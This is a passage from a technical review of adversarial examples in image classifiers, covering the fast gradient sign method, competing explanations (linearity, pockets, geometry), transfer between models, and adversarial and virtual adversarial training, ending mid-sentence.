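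With a deep network, the method could easily have failed. L-BFGS recalculates the gradient after each step and can follow a winding path into a small pocket. The fast gradient sign method looks at the slope once, at the clean image, and jumps. If the loss twisted and turned over that distance, the original slope would be a poor guide to where the jump landed. In fact it worked on most images:

| Test images | Model | ε | Error | Average confidence |
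|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

In the paper's best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after a change with ε = 0.007. Goodfellow wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for general readers, that the change applied to the network's 32-bit input values and was too small to affect the 8-bit image used for publication. Saving the altered photograph as an ordinary image file would therefore have removed the change.

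On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 moves every pixel by about 64 steps out of 255, a distortion roughly four times what the L-BFGS search needed on the 2013 networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate such changes, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

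The 2013 noise tests suggest that changes this large do harm only in some directions. Gal and Smith later compared an attack with random noise on a single network, using synthetic digits derived from MNIST and a limit of 0.2 per pixel. The attack, which used several gradient steps, changed 97 percent of the labels, and random noise of the same magnitude changed 3 percent.

The error rates in the table count against pockets and also favour the linear explanation, which predicted that this crude method would work. The support is indirect, because the attack succeeds whenever the gradient at the clean image still points roughly uphill at a distance of ε, and this would also be true of a gently curved loss. Comparing the actual rise in the loss with the rise that linearity predicts would have been a stricter test. The maxout network classified about a tenth of the altered digits correctly, compared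 with one in a thousand for the softmax classifier, which suggests that curvature gave it some protection. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the linear theory foundational but says it struggles to explain why attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one.

### Following one direction through the errors

If errors lay in fine pockets, an image moved steadily in one direction should pass in and out of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a maxout network with an MNIST image of a 4. They moved the image along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, varying ε from negative to positive values, and plotted the ten class scores. The scores changed almost linearly over long ranges of ε and became extreme as ε grew. The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow range around the original, and the wrong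 labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. In his article, Goodfellow shows the same pattern for a photograph of a car.

Some of that straightness is guaranteed because a maxout network is piecewise linear. Along any line, its scores form straight segments, and the outermost segments continue indefinitely. But piecewise linearity does not guarantee so few bends close to the image or such wide intervals of error. These are good evidence against fine pockets, at least along the plotted line, but weaker evidence that linearity is the cause, because a curved boundary can also have a broad region of errors behind it. The plots also cover very few images and only directions chosen to raise the loss.

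The noise tests by Tabacof and Valle also suggest that adversarial images are not isolated points, which would probably have lost their wrong labels under such strong noise. Early sceptics had suspected that only a guided search with full access to the model could find these images. Tabacof and Valle saw a practical issue here, because errors confined to isolated points or very thin pockets would be much less worrying than errors across large, compact regions.

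Linearity also predicts confident answers far from any real image, since a linear score keeps growing with distance. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel. They counted an error whenever an MNIST classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5:

| Classifier | Noise images labelled as a digit | Average confidence in those labels |
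|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear softmax classifier | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network | 0% | none |

The labels were also uneven. Of the inputs that the maxout network mistook for digits, it classified 45.3 percent as 5s and none as 8s. This pattern fits a few broad regions better than a fine mixture of all ten classes. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step from random noise towards a chosen class produced an image classified as that class 75.3 percent of the time on average, ranging from 24.7 percent for airplanes to 100 percent for frogs and trucks.

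These results support the claim that networks extrapolate much like linear models. They provide less evidence about how networks behave within a few brightness steps of a photograph, where the 2013 examples lay.

### Models that might have resisted

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested other possible causes, including the idea that networks trained only to tell classes apart never learn what real inputs look like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, might be confident only on realistic images. They chose the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine because its gradients can be computed and because it classifies digits well without a separate classifier on top, with an error of 0.88 percent. At ε = 0.25, its error rose to 97.5 percent. This kind of generative training is evidently not enough for robustness, though another kind might still help. The result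 doesn't show whether pockets or linearity are the cause, since either could affect a generative model.

Another possible explanation was that adversarial examples exploit the quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out if several networks' outputs were averaged. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, using different random seeds for the starting weights, the order of the training examples and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The ensemble misclassified 91.1 percent of the digits when they attacked all of it, and still misclassified 87.9 percent when they attacked only one member.

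The second figure is more informative because it counts heavily against the version of the pocket hypothesis in which each network's errors lie in small pockets whose positions depend on chance. If that were true, the other eleven networks would usually have outvoted the one under attack. The linear explanation predicts this ensemble result, but any other cause shared by all twelve networks would produce it too.

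The third test used a model with a deliberately different shape. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds to how close an input is to a stored centre μ. In its simplest form, the output for a class is

p = exp(−b‖x − μ‖²)

where b > 0 controls how quickly the response fades. Far from every centre, all the outputs are close to zero. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4 percent of the digits at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence on the mistakes was only 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on clean digits. Confidence can fall that low because the outputs don't have to add up to 1.

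Goodfellow and colleagues count this as resistance, which is fair for confidence but generous for accuracy. The mathematics suggests why the two came apart. If two classes have centres μ₁ and μ₂ and share the same b, the classifier chooses between them by comparing squared distances, and the ‖x‖² terms cancel:

‖x − μ₂‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2x · (μ₁ − μ₂) + constant

The choice of label is then linear in x, and only the confidence is nonlinear. The same cancellation applies to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which Goodfellow lists among the traditional models he had fooled. The RBF result is therefore decent evidence that linear extrapolation causes the overconfidence, but it isn't a clean test of whether a model with strongly nonlinear boundaries would keep the right label.

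The researchers tried to build such models, including deep RBF networks, but every version with enough curvature to resist the attack had a high error on its own training data. They concluded that there is a tension between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool. They did not blame depth, because a large enough network with a hidden layer can be flat around each training image and still give different images different labels, which a linear model can't do. Ordinary training doesn't require this flatness, but the same paper reports some success with training that does.

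### Why different models share errors

Transfer is hard to explain with pockets. If errors occur only at very precise locations, it is hard to see why networks with different starting weights or training images would make them in the same places, and harder still to see why they would give the same wrong label. Under the linear explanation, the exact location matters little. A perturbation only has to be large enough and point partly along the gradient of the loss, so one that fools one network will also fool another if their gradients are similar.

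To explain the similarity, Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. A linear classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the same data, which is part of what it means to generalize. The directions that fool it should therefore be stable too, and they should fool networks that resemble it into giving the same wrong labels.

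To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. The percentages below show how often the second model gave the same wrong label as maxout:

| Second model | Among all of maxout's mistakes | Among digits that both models misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

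Dividing the first column by the second gives the rate of transfer. The softmax classifier misclassified about 65 percent of the digits that fooled maxout, and the RBF network about 29 percent. The second column tests the hypothesis better because it removes this difference in error rates. Two models that chose wrong digits at random would agree about one time in nine.

The 84.6 percent agreement is the strongest evidence that linearity is a cause of transfer. A deep network and a linear model failed on the same digits and usually gave them the same wrong label. But the RBF network's 54.3 percent is also far above chance. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network has a strong linear component, since it matched the softmax classifier's wrong label 53.6 percent of the time. That is plausible given the cancellation above, but some agreement would occur anyway, because almost any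 classifier is more likely to label a damaged 4 as a 9 than as a 0. The 30-point gap between the softmax and RBF models is therefore a better guide to linearity's contribution than the full 84.6 percent.

The 2013 transfer results fit the linear explanation less well. If networks closely resembled a linear classifier, they should have misclassified the examples made for the most accurate softmax model, but the two networks with hidden layers classified nearly all of them correctly. However, the changes in those examples were only just large enough to cross the softmax model's boundary, and were a quarter the size of those used in 2014, so the 2013 and 2014 results can both be right.

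Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, and acknowledged that it didn't explain every shared mistake. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives a similar assessment of the broader theory. In its account, approximate linearity explains how common adversarial examples are and how easily simple algorithms find them, but the match with observations is only qualitative.

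## Later tests of the two explanations

Linear classifiers had failed under small input changes in both the 2013 and 2014 experiments, but nobody had shown that an accurate linear classifier must fail. In February 2015, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard published *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, which proves a limit on the robustness of linear classifiers that holds for any training method. They define robustness as the average L2 length of the smallest change that flips the label.

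For a linear classifier that makes no mistakes, most of the proof fits in one line. Each image's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by ‖w‖. With two equally common classes whose average images are μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of these distances is

w · (μ₁ − μ₂) / (2‖w‖) ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖

A linear classifier that makes no mistakes can be no more robust than half the distance between the average images of the two classes. If the classifier does make mistakes, this limit rises by an amount proportional to its error rate. When objects appear in many positions and shapes, the average images of two classes are nearly the same, so every accurate linear classifier must be fragile.

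Their toy example uses images of one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can't detect the line's orientation, but it can add up the pixels to separate the classes perfectly. For 2-by-2 images with a = 0.05, a change of length 0.1 fools it. If the pixels are numbered down the left column and then down the right, the quadratic classifier (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) gives 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever a is. An attacker can bring it to zero only by erasing one of the two differences, which takes a change of length 0.71.

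Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard then measured real classifiers, telling 4s from 5s and airplanes from cars, with every image scaled to length 1. All were support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples:

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: test error | Photographs: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
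| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

One study concluded that classifiers are fragile because they are not flexible enough for the task. Its results on digits support this, but its results on photographs mostly don't, since the flexible classifiers made fewer errors but were hardly more robust. The study's theory doesn't settle the matter either. Its upper limit on the robustness of quadratic classifiers is 1.4 on the digits, but the nearest image of the other class is only 0.72 away on average, so the limit is too high to rule anything out.

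They answer that better training might make use of the existing flexibility. Experiments with convolutional networks suggest that adding flexibility alone eventually stops improving robustness. At a similar error rate, a network with two hidden layers was clearly more robust than one with a single layer, but a third layer added little. The far deeper VGG-16 and VGG-19 failed under changes of about 0.3 percent of the image's vector length.

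### More pixels, larger scores

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes add up, so a perturbation's effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score grows too. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n increases, the score w · x and the perturbation's effect w · r grow at the same rate, and their ratio stays constant.

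In 2016, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin tested whether having more pixels makes a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise. Linear SVMs trained on the two versions both had an error of 2.7 percent. Fooling them on 99 percent of the test digits took changes of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both are about 0.16, so by this measure the classifier was no easier to fool with 51 times as many pixels.

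But interpolation is a favourable case for their argument, because each new pixel repeats what its neighbours show and so pushes the score the same way they do. If the pixels' contributions to the clean score mostly cancelled, that score would grow only like √n, where n is the number of pixels, and the effect of a perturbation matched to the weights would grow faster. Which case applies depends on the images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports experimental evidence that dimension affects both whether adversarial examples arise and how well an attacker can choose the wrong label.

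Tanay and Griffin also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, which a person would also find ambiguous. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. The 2014 formula is consistent with this result, giving a smallest ε of 0.5, but it can't predict which datasets will have adversarial examples without the classifier's weights and scores.

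Their third objection is that the changes that fool a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while the changes that fool GoogLeNet look like faint noise.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Suppose that one class sits at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), so the second coordinate never varies. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + kx₂ labels every example correctly for any k. The distance from the examples to the boundary is 1 when k = 0, but only 1/√101, or about 0.1, when k = 10. In the second case, the shortest change that causes a misclassification is almost entirely in the second coordinate.

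More generally, let δ be the angle between the weights and the line joining the two average images. If the boundary passes midway between those averages, its distance from each is

½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ cos δ

This is the 2015 limit multiplied by cos δ. A classifier that picks the class with the nearer average has δ = 0 and reaches the limit. Tilting the boundary from there makes the classifier more fragile but barely reduces its accuracy if the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. In one calculation, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2 percent of the labels but brings the data about six times closer to the boundary.

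Overfitting can cause such a tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 percent of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, a regularized SVM stayed within 3 degrees of the ideal direction. An unregularized SVM tilted 87 degrees, which let it fit every training image, including the noise. Barely visible, noise-like changes to an image then fooled the unregularized SVM, although it was still linear.

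This shows that tilting can produce adversarial examples like those of deep networks. Tanay and Griffin extend the explanation to deep networks as a hypothesis, based on that resemblance. The part about overfitting is the weakest. In their own test on 3s and 7s, normalizing each pixel before training slightly reduced the error, to 1.2 percent, yet the weights tilted about 85 degrees. Overfitting also can't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images, unless the low-variance directions carry real information about the class.

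### Counting the bends

A network whose units replace negative numbers with zero is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, used this to find every point where the network's output bends along a straight line between two images. In the first layer, each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the line, so algebra gives the point where it reaches zero. Those points divide the line into pieces, and the algorithm repeats the calculation within each piece for the next layer.

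Researchers later tested the linear explanation, which they took to assume that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. The line between the two images crossed many pieces. On MNIST, the function typically had more bends per unit of length in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method than in a random direction. The median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

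This result rules out exact linearity, but Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed only that networks are nearly linear. A function with many bends can still be nearly linear if each bend is slight. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore ran a second test, comparing the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the path from it. The average error was over 250 percent, so they also rejected the claim that networks are nearly linear.

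The second result is more damaging, though not decisive. It shows that the gradient at an image describes the network nearby poorly, but not that it is a poor guide for an attacker. A gradient can change greatly without changing the slope along the line. If it goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), it changes by 250 percent of its original length, but a step along the first axis still raises the loss by the same amount. Every line in the test also ended at a misclassified image, so the original gradient had pointed in a useful direction each time.

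Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer bends than ordinary ones. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that blames "too much" linearity, since the most robust networks were the most linear. The best reply is that the steepness of a classifier's score matters more than its linearity. For example, the classifier for half-black and half-white images is perfectly linear but hard to fool, because its score changes slowly compared with the gap between the classes.

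### Most points near a boundary

Adversarial examples may also result from the geometry of high-dimensional space. According to Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, David Choi suggested this at the reading group in November 2014, a month before the linear explanation appeared. He reasoned that because most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, most points will be close to some decision boundary unless the classes are very far apart. The share of a ball's volume that lies within 1 percent of the radius from the surface rises from 3 percent in three dimensions to 99.96 percent in 784.

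Later theorems quantify how close points lie to a boundary in high dimensions. If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and a flat boundary cuts the sphere in half, more than 99.9 percent of the points lie within 0.15 of the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, that distance shrinks to 0.011. No curved boundary that divides the sphere equally can keep the points farther away. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives similar limits on the distance to the boundary for data from a smooth generative model, a function that turns random numbers into images without abrupt jumps. It also proves that some perturbations transfer between different classifiers with low error.

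A limit on every classifier also applies to people, but people still recognise images that fool a network. So for natural images, either the limit is much larger than an adversarial change or the theorems' assumptions don't hold. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* found that real data violate key assumptions of these theorems and concluded that geometry alone may not be enough.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli instead attribute adversarial examples to the shape of the network's classes. They collected images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network put in a given class with more than 90 percent confidence. These images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of a class vary along only 10 to 20. A region that extends in almost every direction should pass close to any image. Across 18 networks,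 the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes, although even the best network's classes had about 250 dimensions.

The high measured dimension partly results from how the researchers made the images. They started each one from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified it with high confidence. If that takes only a short step, the finished images are still almost pure noise, which varies in every dimension, so the high dimension and the short distance are largely the same fact. Their toy model, which treats a class as a randomly placed ellipsoid, also predicts distances that are too large. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image, and filling every dimension reduces it from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, while the attacks in the study could move an image by at most 1.7.

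### Random weights and trained weights

Geometry also does not explain why adversarial examples are easy to find. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* points out that a decision boundary can be near every image even if a single gradient step cannot find it. Theorists have studied this question in networks with random weights, which are simple enough for proofs.

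The simplest case is a single random weight vector w and an image x with d values. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so w · x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d in size. A change to the image of roughly ‖x‖/√d along the weights is enough to flip the sign. Here the contributions to the clean score mostly cancel, so the dimension-counting argument works.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves nearly the same rate for random networks whose layers get narrower with depth, and shows that gradient descent in small steps finds the adversarial change. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough when the random network has two layers. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the existence result to deeper networks. It also gives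 the best theoretical answer to the bend-counting experiment. The gradient of such a network can change abruptly at each bend, but over short distances the network stays very close to linear, and the deviation shrinks as the layers get wider.

Recent work has extended this to convolutional networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the geometric approach. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reduces the distance to ‖x‖/√d, essentially the smallest possible, and proves that one gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation. It assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the layers don't widen too quickly.

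For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 1/√d is 0.26 percent, close to the 0.3 percent change that fooled trained VGG networks in 2015. The match may be a coincidence, because the theorems establish only how the distance scales with d. They also concern random networks, which can't recognise anything, and training could in principle remove the weakness.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training can favour fragile networks even when a robust one exists. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with an idealized form of gradient descent. The cause is gradient descent's known tendency to maximize the margin, which theorists usually credit with helping networks generalize.

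*Feature Averaging* (2024) describes how this can happen. Suppose a class consists of 100 clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. A unit that detects a single cluster gives its centre a score of 1, and an attacker needs a change of length 1 to reduce that score to zero. Gradient descent tends instead to give each unit a weighted average of many centres. A unit that weights all 100 equally can still recognise every cluster, but a change of length 1/√100, or 0.1, spread across all the centres, reduces its score to zero. The network could have kept the clusters apart, as Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard hoped flexible classifiers would, but training didn't lead it to. The proof covers two-layer networks on artificial data, so its relevance to AlexNet is a conjecture.

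### What survives of each account

The most direct evidence on both explanations comes from Paiton and colleagues, who found about 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which barely noticeable changes fooled a CIFAR-10 network. They also sampled random combinations of those directions. The decision boundary usually stayed close there too, and its distance grew smoothly as they added directions. They could use only boundary points with valid pixel values, which for the ordinary network meant at least 40 percent of the samples. Despite this limit, isolated pockets would be unlikely to produce such a pattern.

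The only part of the pocket hypothesis that still stands is that random sampling rarely finds the errors. In his notes *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), Shalizi observes that some defences add random noise to an altered image, which usually restores the right label. He infers that adversarial changes must be atypical in some sense. This is compatible with large regions of error, because random noise can miss those too.

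The 50 directions are also evidence against exact linearity. A linear classifier with ten classes chooses its label from nine independent score differences, so apart from the effect of pixel limits, a search like this one would find at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues also found that training on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter and more distant, which agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding about robust networks.

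A narrower linear claim is better supported. Near an image, the gradient usually remains a good enough guide for a short step to cause a mistake. This explains why one-step attacks succeed, and it has been proved for wide random networks. It doesn't explain why a trained network responds so steeply to changes that people ignore. Tilting and feature averaging are possible explanations, but the evidence for both comes mainly from linear classifiers and small networks. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that researchers still had no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

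## Training on adversarial examples to reduce ordinary error

Researchers first proposed using adversarial examples to make networks more accurate on ordinary images, and later to defend against attackers. Separately trained networks made some of the same errors, so Szegedy and colleagues suggested that training on the altered images might help a network generalize.

### A pool of examples for every layer

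Szegedy and his colleagues tried training on adversarial examples with an MNIST network that had two hidden layers of 100 units. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples made against the network into the original training set. During training, they kept replacing a random part of the pool with new examples so that it reflected the network's current weaknesses.

They also altered the outputs of the hidden layers. A hidden layer turns an image into a list of 100 numbers, and the layers above it receive only that list. They could therefore use the same kind of search to look for a small change to the list that misleads those layers. Each layer had its own pool of altered examples, used to train only the layers above it, and training alternated between the pools.

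The network trained on adversarial examples, with weight decay but no dropout, had a test error below 1.2 percent. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6 percent with weight decay alone and about 1.3 percent with carefully applied dropout. On 10,000 test digits, the adversarially trained network made fewer than 120 mistakes, compared with 160 for weight decay alone and about 130 with dropout. Such counts would vary by about 11 by chance alone, so the gain over weight decay is probably real, but the gain over dropout may not be. Szegedy and colleagues called the experiments preliminary.

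In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", training on adversarial examples improved accuracy only when it included perturbations to the hidden layers, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. Training on altered digit images alone did not improve accuracy.

### Fresh examples from one gradient step

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow L-BFGS search with the fast gradient sign method and trained on a mixed loss:

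J̃(x, y) = α J(x, y) + (1 − α) J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

J is the ordinary training loss and α is the weight on clean images. Goodfellow and his colleagues set α to 0.5, their first guess, which worked well enough that they didn't try other values. They got good results with a perturbation size of ε = 0.25. The procedure makes new adversarial examples against the current weights at every step, so it doesn't need a stored pool of them.

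"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested adversarial training on the permutation-invariant version of MNIST, in which a model may not use information about which pixels are neighbours. This rules out convolutional networks. Adversarial training lowered the error of a maxout network with dropout from 0.94 percent to 0.84 percent. The difference is ten of the 10,000 test images, which chance could easily produce.

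The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, which made it overfit slightly and raised its ordinary error to 1.14 percent. Error on clean validation digits had levelled off but error on adversarial ones had not, so they used the adversarial error instead to decide when to stop training, then retrained on all 60,000 digits. Four of five runs had a test error of 0.77 percent and the fifth had 0.83 percent, averaging 0.782 percent.

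This was the best result reported on the task, though not statistically distinguishable from the 0.79 percent error of an earlier method, a deep Boltzmann machine fine-tuned with dropout. The network made about 36 fewer mistakes than the same large network trained normally, and results were similar across five runs. Some of that improvement may come from the new stopping rule.

Resistance to attack improved far more than accuracy on ordinary images did. Error on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When the network still misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was 81.4 percent.

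The 17.9 percent error rate applies to only one attack. The new network misclassified 19.6 percent of the examples made for the original network, a slightly higher rate than for examples made for the new network itself. A single gradient step on the new network therefore didn't always find the most damaging change to an image. In 2018, Goodfellow described a similar problem, gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without making the decision boundary secure.

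### Why the two papers disagreed about hidden layers

Perturbing the hidden layers was essential in 2013, but in 2014 perturbing the input usually worked better. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of unit. The 2013 network used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of fixed size always matters. The outputs of the maxout units used in 2014 have no upper limit. Training can make them a hundred times larger and shrink the next layer's weights to match, and the same perturbation then has almost no effect.

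Rotating the vector of hidden values avoids this problem because the change grows in proportion to the values. The researchers successfully trained maxout networks this way, but it reduced ordinary error much less than perturbing the input did. On a different model whose units saturate, perturbing the input and perturbing the hidden layers worked about equally well.

This explains why hidden-layer perturbations did poorly in 2014, but not why input perturbations had failed in 2013. The size of the changes may be part of the reason, though neither paper tested this. On similar networks, the L-BFGS changes had a distortion of about 0.06, while the 2014 method changed every pixel by 0.25.

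The papers also report different results for the highest layers, which Szegedy and colleagues had found most useful. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbing the final hidden layer made the network underfit, and their best hidden-layer results never involved it. Only a linear softmax layer sits above that layer, and a linear layer can't learn to ignore small changes around every training example.

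Later evidence favours perturbing the input rather than a hidden layer, at least for units whose output has no upper limit. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) compared the two on CIFAR-10 in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. Their network was 89.0 percent accurate on clean photographs when trained with perturbed inputs and 83.2 percent when trained with a perturbed hidden layer. The network trained with a perturbed hidden layer was also easier to fool.

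### How it differs from an L1 penalty

For logistic regression, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, which shows what adversarial training does to the weights. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let t = y(w · x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−t)). An attacker who may move each pixel by ε can reduce t by at most ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Training on the worst case therefore minimizes

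log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − t))

An ordinary L1 penalty, a standard way to discourage large weights, gives

log(1 + exp(−t)) + λ‖w‖₁

(The formula printed in the 2014 paper multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y as well, which would reward large weights whenever y is −1.)

The same quantity appears inside the logarithm in one case and outside it in the other. If ε‖w‖₁ and λ‖w‖₁ both equal 1, the two methods add these amounts to the loss:

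| t | Ordinary loss | Added by adversarial training | Added by L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.186 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 1 |

Once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin, the adversarial penalty almost disappears, while the L1 penalty keeps pushing the weights towards zero. On examples the classifier gets badly wrong, the two penalties are nearly the same. Adversarial training can therefore make underfitting worse.

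Huang and colleagues extend the formula to other limits on the attacker. If the perturbation has an L2 length of at most c, for example, the penalty becomes c times the L2 norm of the weights. When a flat boundary can separate two classes perfectly, plain logistic regression has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss. They show that training against an adversary guarantees finite weights in this case only if the gap between the classes is less than 2c, so that the attacker can close it. They therefore call the method a weaker regularizer than an added penalty.

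L1 is even harsher with more than two classes. It treats all the class scores as if an attacker could shift them by the maximum amount at once, but a single perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class. This made the penalty too strong for Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout networks. When they applied it to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε they used for adversarial training, left the network stuck at over 5 percent error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but didn't improve its accuracy on new digits.

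### Random noise as a control

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on noisy digits to check whether the direction of the change mattered. In one version they added or subtracted 0.25 at random at each pixel, and in the other they drew each change uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25. Training on noise gave essentially no protection against adversarial examples. These networks misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 percent of them, respectively, compared with 89.4 percent after ordinary training.

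They concluded that noise also failed to reproduce the benefit for ordinary accuracy, but they gave no clean error rates for the noise-trained networks. A year later, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, made that comparison on the same version of MNIST, averaging ten runs of their own networks:

| Training | Clean test error |
|---|---|
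| Ordinary | 1.11% |
| Random noise | 0.843% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 0.788% |
| Adversarial, L2 norm | 0.708% |
| Virtual adversarial | 0.637% |

Training with random noise improved accuracy on clean digits by about four fifths as much as adversarial training under the maximum norm. The noise had roughly the same length as in the 2014 controls, although the networks were of a different kind. So the direction of the perturbation matters a lot for resisting attacks, but much less for accuracy on clean digits.

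### Training without labels

The last row of the table is Miyato and colleagues' own method. Adversarial training looks for the change that most lowers the probability of the correct label. Virtual adversarial training looks for the change that most alters the network's prediction, whatever that prediction is. It measures the alteration by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of class probabilities p and q is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) and is zero when they are identical. The loss for an image x with label y is

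−log p(y | x) + λ · max KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + r) )

where the maximum is over all r with an L2 length of at most ε. The researchers set λ to 1 in all their experiments.

The divergence has its minimum value, zero, at r = 0, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues therefore take a tiny step in a random direction, calculate the gradient at that point, and use the gradient's direction for the full perturbation. Repeating these steps would bring the perturbation closer to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, but one round was enough in practice.

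The second term doesn't contain the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. That is where the method cut ordinary error most:

| Data | Labelled training images | Ordinary training | Virtual adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 21.98% | 2.33% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 7.25% | 1.36% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1,000 | 43.21% | 24.63% |
| Small objects (NORB) | 1,000 | 20.00% | 9.88% |

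The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary networks were trained only on the labelled images. But the method also beat most others that use unlabelled data. On MNIST, only the ladder network did better, with an error of 1.06 percent from 100 labels.

### Penalizing sensitivity directly

Gu and Rigazio took a different route in 2014. Their deep contractive network never sees an adversarial example. It adds a penalty for how strongly the output y responds to small changes in the input x:

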